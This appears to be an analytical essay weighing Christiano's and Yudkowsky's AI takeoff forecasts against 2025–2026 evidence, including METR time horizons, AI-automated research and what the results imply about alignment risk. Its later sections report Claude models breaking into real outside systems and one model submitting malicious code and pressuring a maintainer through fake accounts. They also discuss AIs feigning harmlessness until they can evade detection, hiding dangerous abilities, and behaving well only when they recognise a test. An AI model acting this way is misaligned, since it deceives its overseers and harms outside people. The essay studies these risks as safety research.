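Steady progress can look like a sudden jump when a test counts an answer as correct only if every symbol is right. A model whose accuracy per symbol rises from 50% to 80% may seem to gain little on long answers, and then further steady improvement takes it from failure to success. When Schaeffer's team scored answers by how many symbols were wrong, most of the jumps disappeared.

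This finding explains many sudden abilities, but they are still sudden for the people affected. A program that is 90% correct may not run, and an attack that gets nine steps out of ten right usually fails. Forecasters can sometimes see an ability coming, though, by tracking partial success. Some changes are abrupt even on a smooth measure. Small language models learn to continue repeated patterns during a short stretch of training, and their prediction error drops visibly as they do. A large model could go through many such changes, each important for one task but too small to show in the overall curve.

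One forum forecast was that there would be at least 100 cases of sudden abilities by 2030. On the loosest reading, it came true in 2022, when Wei's team listed 137. If a case counts only when the ability also jumps under a scoring rule that gives partial credit, most of those examples probably fail, and the forecast is still open. Neither count is much evidence about takeoff, because Wei's team compared models of different sizes, often without testing any in between. An ability that appears suddenly as size increases might have developed gradually if someone had trained models of the missing sizes.

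### Time horizons since 2019

The best-known measure of general AI progress is now the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR gives the same tasks, mostly in software, to skilled people and AI models, and records how long the people take. A model's time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

| Date | Model | Time horizon |
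|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | 2 seconds |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | 9 seconds |
| March 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 36 seconds |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| March 2025 | Best model | About 1 hour |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |
| November 2026 | Best public models | Up to 27 hours |

GPT-3 came 15 months after GPT-2, and its time horizon was about four and a half times as long. That is a doubling about every seven months, the same as the long-run average.

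Growth has since sped up. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put it at about 3.6 months, or 110 days. Yearly growth has risen from a factor of about 3.3 to a factor of 10.

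Greenblatt had seen reasonably good arguments for a jump. Developers were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, and he thought this might raise the time horizon to eight hours by August 2025. The horizon did not reach eight hours by then, and he saw no very large jumps that year despite several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's.

The figures in the table do not all come from the same test, so comparing them requires care. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, which made them too short for the newest models. In early 2026 METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, which cut its estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 from nine minutes to four. Lower scores for old models make the curve steeper, even though the models themselves have not changed.

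METR extended the test again in November 2026, with far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The 27-hour figure comes from new tasks whose answers can be checked. Going from one hour to 27 in 20 months means doubling every 4.2 months, somewhat slower than every 3.6 months. The difference may come from the change of tasks or the choice of starting point, but either rate is much faster than the rate before 2024.

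### A steeper slope is not a jump

A jump puts a measure ahead of its trend all at once, while a steeper slope pulls it ahead gradually, so people have time to notice. To tell the two apart, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability. The researchers fitted each curve to the earlier results, checked how well it predicted the next six months, then repeated this with more and more of the data.

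The four measures were Epoch AI's own capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score; METR's time horizon; an index of mathematics tests; and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks. Progress on the first three had clearly sped up since 2023. A pair of straight lines predicted them best, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump above the others and then improved two to three times as fast.

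The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not trained models for such conditions. The three measures that did show acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning is easiest to use because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warned that progress elsewhere may not have accelerated as much. Several smoothly accelerating curves also fitted the data almost as well as the two lines, so the change may not have been sudden.

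Vanessa Kosoy described this pattern in 2021, in her exchange with Christiano about crowded fields. She guessed that a new idea usually changes how fast a technology improves, rather than putting it far ahead immediately, because the first version needs a lot of work. People who extend the old trend will be wrong even though progress never jumps. Similarly, the number of books in western Europe doubled every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years afterwards, and the record temperature for superconductors rose about 14 times as fast after 1987.

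Christiano told Kosoy that such changes were broadly compatible with his view, as long as people could see the new method coming. Some people could see reasoning models coming, because OpenAI had a prototype by November 2023, about ten months before it released one. But only insiders could follow that stage closely, and anyone who had relied on the public trend would have underestimated progress over the next two years.

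### Did any model of 2026 break the trend?

The best candidate is Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Its time horizon was about 12 hours, compared with about five for Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier. Between the two releases, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than 15 and a 20% chance of more than 40 (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). By March she thought this forecast was much too low.

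By AI Impacts' method, Opus 4.6 came about six months ahead of the long-run trend of one doubling every 210 days. Going from five hours to 12 takes about 1.3 doublings, or almost nine months at that rate, but it happened in two and a half months. Compared with the faster trend of 2025, Opus 4.6 came about three months early.

Even these figures are doubtful, because the test had too few long tasks to measure such a strong model. METR's 95% range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The low end would mean there was no jump, and the high end would put the model about two years ahead of the long-run trend. The tasks Opus 4.6 could complete reliably were also much shorter than the headline number. METR first estimated that it could complete tasks of only about an hour with an 80% success rate.

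The best public models reached 27 hours in November, close to Cotra's original forecast of 24, though on different tasks. If Opus 4.6 had begun a much faster trend, with doublings every two months, the figure would have passed 200 hours by then. Its result looks more like an early or lucky point on a steep curve.

### AI that does AI research

Progress on benchmarks is only indirect evidence about takeoff, because both sides expected the decisive change to come when AI speeds up AI research. They disagreed about how much AI would help with that research before it could do everything. Christiano expected years of partial help, while Yudkowsky thought that stage could last only days. In their November 2021 conversation, Yudkowsky said that AI able to replace people at designing better robots sounded to him as if the world was about to end or already had. He also doubted that AI would do all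 AI research before the world ended.

In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander guesses that Yudkowsky might defend this by arguing that no AI could do two thirds of the work of AI research without being general enough to do all of it. Alexander rejects the argument because interns do much of the work in some laboratories but still need a brilliant professor for the rest.

In late 2026, AI does some, but not all, AI research. Anthropic estimated in September that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that in October its agents completed, without help, about 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours,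 up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

Models seem weakest at judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a research direction is similar to these tasks, because the results are slow and hard to check.

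METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal data to estimate how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes the result as about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought work done by AI probably accounted for most of the increase, and it saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration.

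Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Researchers at both organizations were unsure how to interpret much of the evidence.

The reports favor Christiano on the point he cared about most. AI has helped with AI research since at least 2021, when programmers began to use Codex, and it now does a substantial share of that research. In September 2021, Yudkowsky sketched a scenario in which an AI tentatively helps with a company's other experiments, and the next generation redesigns itself and hides from its operators. He offered this only as one possibility, but many generations of models have helped with research without such a leap. His doubt about AI doing all the research is untested, because people still lead most of it.

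Gradual automation can still end in a sudden speedup. If AI does its share of the work instantly and people do the rest at their usual pace, research speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − share), which rises steeply as the share approaches 1.

| Share of research done by AI | Speed of research |
|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 75% | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

Raising AI's share of the work from zero to 50% only doubles the speed, but raising it from 90% to 99% multiplies the speed by ten. Real research would not speed up so neatly, because experiments need computing power and time to run, and people can move to the tasks that AI does badly. But the table shows why a steady rise in AI's share could look unimportant until shortly before AI does all the work. The share is worth tracking because it rises well before the speed does.

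Christiano expected the pace of research to keep doubling at shrinking intervals, first six months and then three. If each interval is half the last, they total only twelve months. METR's estimate covers one company, not the whole field, and AI may not have caused all of the doubling. Even so, if October 2026 was the first step in Christiano's series, the second would come around April 2027 and the series would end by October 2027. Mowshowitz's simple extrapolation gave a similar date, with AI that fully improves itself less than a year away.

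## What do the results say about how hard alignment is?

The resolved forecasts provide very little evidence about how hard alignment is. A result can change the estimated odds of a sudden takeoff, but this changes the estimated chance of catastrophe only if a sudden takeoff is more dangerous than a gradual one. Christiano thinks it is, while Yudkowsky thinks people would probably fail at alignment either way.

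### From a forecast to a level of risk

Suppose, as an invented example, that people have a 20% chance of permanently losing control of AI if takeoff is gradual and a 60% chance if it is sudden. The total risk is an average of the two, weighted by how likely each kind of takeoff is:

total risk = (chance of sudden × risk if sudden) + (chance of gradual × risk if gradual)

If a sudden takeoff has a 30% chance, the total risk is 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 20%, or 32%. If it has a 50% chance, the total risk is 40%. Christiano said in advance that an Olympiad gold would move him from 30% to 50%, which would add eight percentage points to the risk. The gold seems to justify a smaller change, from 30% to about 34%, which would add less than two.

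The increase is the change in probability multiplied by the gap between the two risks, so it depends heavily on how wide that gap is.

| Risk if gradual | Risk if sudden | Total at 30% sudden | Total at 50% sudden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 22% | 33% |
| 20% | 60% | 32% | 40% |
| 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 95% | 99% | 96% | 97% |

Someone who holds the views in the last row could lose every argument about takeoff speed and remain almost exactly as worried as before.

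A sudden takeoff also has some advantages, so the gap between it and a gradual one may be narrower than people assume. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander points out that whoever built the first powerful AI would control the whole process and could do everything right without persuading governments. In a gradual takeoff, many companies and states compete and nobody is in charge. Alexander ends with a comment by Raemon, who finds the gradual world potentially more frightening because the strategic situation keeps changing, so plans go out of date, and fairly simple systems might kill everyone before self-improving AI exists. People who dealt with the simple systems would still need a plan for the self-improving ones.

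The calculation only works if "sudden" means the same thing throughout. In a comment on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, a point-by-point LessWrong review of what Yudkowsky and Christiano wrote about alignment in 2022, a reader reported that Christiano had just told them he gave a gradual takeoff only a 40% chance by his doubling test. Using the remaining 60% as the chance of a sudden takeoff in the formula above would raise the total risk to 44%. But when Christiano last explained such numbers, he put most of his "sudden" probability on takeoffs close to the dividing line, which give people nearly as much warning as gradual ones. Suppose those borderline takeoffs carry a 25% risk and abrupt ones carry 60%. If he once gave 15% to each kind and now gives 50% to borderline takeoffs and 10% to abrupt ones, the total risk is about 27% both before and after.

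An early success like the Olympiad gold could also raise the risk by bringing AI closer. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, an older interview, Christiano put the risk from AI at about 10%, or somewhat more if AI came soon, and thought good preparation might halve it. If he meant 15% if transformative AI arrives by 2040 and 8% if it arrives later, then raising the chance of arrival by 2040 from 25% to 40%, as he said a gold would make him do, adds about one percentage point to the risk.

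### Christiano: gradual, but not safe

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, which gives 43 reasons to expect that building AGI will kill everyone. Christiano answered later that month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He thought there was a good chance that a catastrophe would look like an abrupt coup, with AI systems taking power permanently and people having little opportunity to resist. He expected AI to go from having a large impact to transforming the world beyond recognition within years, with a real chance that it would take only months. He said this speed made alignment harder. On his view, people could watch AI change the economy for years and still be surprised when they lost control of it.

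He also doubted that markets would force anyone to solve alignment. Companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving it, so they may not run into its hardest parts until it is too late.

He disagreed with Yudkowsky mainly about how much people can learn before the first critical try at alignment, meaning the first time a failure would be irreversible. He accepted that they have to get alignment right on that try, but rejected the claim that earlier experiments and failures can teach them nothing. For example, researchers can study in advance whether an AI is behaving well only to deceive its developers. He concluded that the lack of outside pressure makes the institutional problem vastly harder but affects the scientific one much less.

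Gradual progress supports this in three ways. Developers keep training their models as they become more capable, so a safety method never has to carry over directly from a very weak system to a very strong one. Training also rewards impressive results, so Christiano expected it to weed out any AI that held back its abilities while waiting for a chance to strike. By the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it should also be able to greatly speed up alignment research. He granted that this help doesn't remove the problem, since people who can't solve alignment have no obvious reason to expect that AI will.

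The last argument is weaker than it looks. If AI doubles the speed of alignment research and all other AI research, researchers complete the same amount of alignment work before each new level of ability, but in half the time, so companies and governments have half as long to react. Christiano's argument depends on AI helping with alignment at least as much as with everything else, and the commenters on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* disagreed about whether it does. One argued that developers train models mainly on work that is easy to check, such as programming, while the alignment work that matters most is conceptual and hard to check. Another answered that the published results of automated safety research were already stronger than those of automated capabilities research, partly because safety experiments need less computing power. The first replied that those results were not examples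 of the work needed to align a superintelligence.

### Yudkowsky: one try, however smooth the approach

In 2021, Yudkowsky responded to the idea that the economy would double over four years before AGI with "FINE. SO WHAT. EVERYONE STILL DIES." Nobody would have learned from the economic boom how to align the AGI that followed.

He also argued that an AI's behavior can change abruptly while its abilities grow smoothly. He said that an AI that can hide only 95% of what it is doing will do nothing suspicious because it expects to be caught, while one that is certain it can hide everything will act. Alexander gives a numerical example in which an AI with an IQ of 200 wants to destroy humanity but would need an IQ of 800 to build the necessary weapon. If its IQ doubles every six months, its best strategy is to pretend to be harmless for a year.

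A commenter on the 2026 review made a similar point about risk. In the commenter's example, models' capabilities start at −50 on a scale where everything below zero is harmless, and rise by one point a month. For fifty months every model is safe and every safety method seems to work, and then models become dangerous without any jump in capabilities. A long record of harmless models is therefore weak evidence that the next one will be harmless, unless researchers know how far the models are from zero.

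Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, restated the case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arguing that people will have only one chance to align a superintelligence and will fail. Clara Collier, an editor at the magazine Asterisk, objected in *More Was Possible* (2025) that this conclusion needs a fast takeoff, which the book barely mentions. She argued that if AI progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast, people can learn from weaker systems and will have more than one chance. Yudkowsky replied that his arguments did not depend on a fast takeoff, but Collier was not persuaded.

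A researcher at MIRI defended the book in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, comparing superintelligence to an asteroid detected late. Engineers already have spacecraft and useful knowledge, but if their one attempt to deflect the asteroid misses, everyone dies. The researcher argued that weaker AI likewise lets people practice on easier problems but doesn't give them a second attempt at the hard one. The researcher also said that the book's takeover story deliberately features an AI that can't improve itself much until it controls the planet.

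In the comments, Collier narrowed her claim. She thought gradual progress meant only that people might be fine, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares had set out to prove that everyone would die. She thought there was a wide range of ability in which AI would be better than human experts but still unable to take over the world alone. The outcome in that range would depend heavily on how people responded, including people working with other AI systems. Biologists had told her, for instance, that an AI could not engineer the organisms in takeover stories without many slow experiments. She also asked why studying current models would not help anyone contain the AI in the book if it is only a stronger version of them.

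The asteroid comparison is right that practice is not a second attempt. But it doesn't settle how much practice helps, and on that question Collier has the stronger argument. Someone who is nearly certain of failure has to believe that lessons from weaker systems will hardly carry over, and the most natural reason to believe this is a sudden jump. Someone who puts the risk at, say, 30% doesn't have to assume a jump.

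The dependence on takeoff is clearest in *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, a review by Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who once worked with Yudkowsky and Soares. He describes a version of the argument in which superintelligence arrives in a world very similar to today's, either because weaker AI has had hardly any effect or because superintelligence comes very soon. He used to make this argument himself, until he began to change his mind about takeoff speeds. He doesn't think it is the version Yudkowsky and Soares intend.

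Other parts of the case for worry have little to do with takeoff. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) identifies the questions as how hard alignment is, whether an AI's attempt to take over would succeed, and what happens before the first superhuman AI. Forecasts about takeoff are mainly relevant to the last. The philosopher William MacAskill is more optimistic than many about the risk of an AI takeover, but according to *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he rejects the idea that everything will be fine as long as capability trends hold.

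### Would anyone notice the danger in time?

Both men also made predictions about warning signs, which bear more directly on alignment than their predictions about medals or revenue. Christiano wrote in a 2018 essay that incredibly powerful AI would emerge in a world where crazy things were already happening and "probably everyone is already freaking out". In 2021 he told Yudkowsky that by "crazy" he meant events like Google spending hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research.

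By 2022 he expected less from public alarm. He thought there would probably be no strong consensus about the danger until AI posed a meaningful risk of catastrophe every year, and that the world might well respond uselessly even if a consensus formed. In 2019 he had given even odds that humanity would rise to a new challenge with very high stakes, but Covid lowered his confidence. This revision makes his view harder to test, because either strong or weak public alarm would now be consistent with it.

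Yudkowsky had used Covid to answer the 2018 prediction. The world was certainly upset about the virus, he said, but rich countries with their own vaccines did not rush to build more factories. He expected weaker AI to give warning signs that developers would misread. At some point an AI would understand its situation well enough to avoid actions that its operators would notice and dislike, and the operators would most likely be pleased with its behaviour. He thought it less likely that they would recognise the danger, stop and try to fix it. Even then he expected them to fail, and somebody else to go ahead if they held back.

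*Will there be warning shots?* (2025), part of the book's online supplement, develops this point. Around 2010, people sometimes argued that the world would take notice if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape. Models have since done both in laboratory tests, and Yudkowsky and Soares describe the reaction as a collective shrug. They think people will already be used to each further sign by the time it appears, since an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet.

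Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that developers can learn much from failures they don't understand. After a fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to worn wiring beside a leaky cooling line, and six of the seven crews later sent to land on the Moon succeeded. By contrast, when an AI model misbehaves, its developer retrains it until the behavior is rare, without finding out what went wrong inside it. A disaster bad enough to alarm everyone would probably involve a fairly weak AI, so people might draw the wrong lesson. If a terrorist used AI to make a plague, for example, companies might say they needed to quickly build a better AI for defense. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a small disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence if politicians who already wanted one were ready to act.

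### The warning signs of 2026

The clearest signs so far came from security tests in the summer of 2026. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in any of the four.

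In a separate July test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had switched off the model's cybersecurity safeguards, and it says no harm resulted. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the institute reports that it then replayed the scenario. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, although when asked separately it often said that attacking would be harmful.

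Christiano had expected failures like these, which do little damage and which researchers can reproduce and study. They also fit Yudkowsky's view, because he never denied that weaker systems would misbehave visibly. The most interesting result is that newer Claude models attacked less in the replays and also said more often that they were being tested. Researchers can't tell from the attack rate alone whether the newer models are better aligned or behave well because they recognise a test. Better alignment would mean that ordinary trial and error is working. Good behavior that depends on recognising a test would be the warning sign that Yudkowsky expected operators to misread.

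The developers did not misread the incidents in the way Yudkowsky thought most likely. Anthropic publicly called its models' behavior misaligned and the conduct in the British test "a severe form of dishonesty". OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, though he said no incident had prompted the delay.

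Two leading companies stopped work on their best models for safety reasons, which is modest evidence against Yudkowsky's expectations. But the pauses were short. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Anthropic's pause would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The pauses also don't show whether the companies can fix the problem, which was the part of his forecast that mattered most to him.

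In October METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. It was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If METR is correct, the absence of a catastrophe so far is not evidence that alignment is easy, because both Christiano and Yudkowsky expected that models this weak would not take over the world.

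Governments have reacted more slowly. By 4 December members of the US Congress had made three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, none of which is law, according to the publication Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would set up a regulator and let the government block dangerous models. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. If AI that fully improves itself is less than a year away, as a simple extrapolation of METR's latest figures suggests, those measures would come too late even if Congress passed them immediately.

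This falls short of everyone freaking out, but Christiano was predicting the reaction when incredibly powerful AI arrives, so his prediction hasn't failed yet. Yudkowsky complained that during Covid the measures he considered obvious were not even under discussion. Politicians are now discussing measures of that kind for AI, which is somewhat better than his comparison suggested. Neither man gave probabilities for any of this, so we can't compute a likelihood ratio for the events of 2026.

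*Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, which predates these incidents, found that four years of progress had favored Christiano's view. In 2022 he predicted that developers would train AI on small tasks with quick feedback, then combine these abilities in large projects alongside people. The review considers this a good description of current practice. This matters for alignment because models then do work close to what they were trained on, and people can check it along the way. A commenter objected that alignment assurance was still getting worse, because Anthropic's methods for detecting misalignment relied on models being unable to hide it, and newer models were becoming better able to hide it.

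### Forecasts that would separate the two views

One forecast about alignment is due at the end of 2026. In September 2022 Yudkowsky asked on Manifold whether people would by then understand any useful pattern inside a large language model whose meaning would have been unfamiliar to AI and cognitive science in 2006. According to a commenter on the 2026 review, he bet the probability down to 25%. Christiano had called him unreasonably pessimistic about this kind of research but gave no probability. If Christiano had said 50%, a yes would be one bit of evidence for him, and a no would be about 0.6 bits for Yudkowsky. The commenter noted that even a clear no would be ambiguous, because it could mean either that researchers had failed or that the patterns inside the models were simple and familiar.

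The two men's arguments suggest other questions on which they should disagree. The answers in this table follow from their writing, but neither man has endorsed them.

| Question | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI can do all AI research, will it invent an alignment method that outside evaluators find works on the next generation of models? | Probably | Probably not |
| Will several safety methods fail together after a modest gain in capabilities? | Unlikely | Likely at some point |
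| Will evaluators discover that a model has been hiding a dangerous ability for months? | Rarely, since training selects against it | More often as models understand their situation better |
| Will developers be able to trace a serious incident to a cause inside the model and fix that cause? | Increasingly | No, they will only make the behavior rarer |

The question about new alignment methods is the most useful, because success would count against Yudkowsky before any catastrophe, and repeated failure would count against Christiano. The question about safety methods failing together tests Christiano's view more than Yudkowsky's. If the methods collapse after a small gain in capabilities, Christiano's main reason for hope would be seriously weakened, but if they keep working, Yudkowsky can say that the critical moment has not come.

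A hidden ability is hard to bet on because a model that hides it well looks the same as a model that lacks it. Evaluators can help tell the two apart by training a copy of the model to do its best on the dangerous task and comparing the results with the model's ordinary scores. For the British scenario, they could agree in advance how to make the next model believe it is not being tested, then ask each side to forecast how often it will attack.
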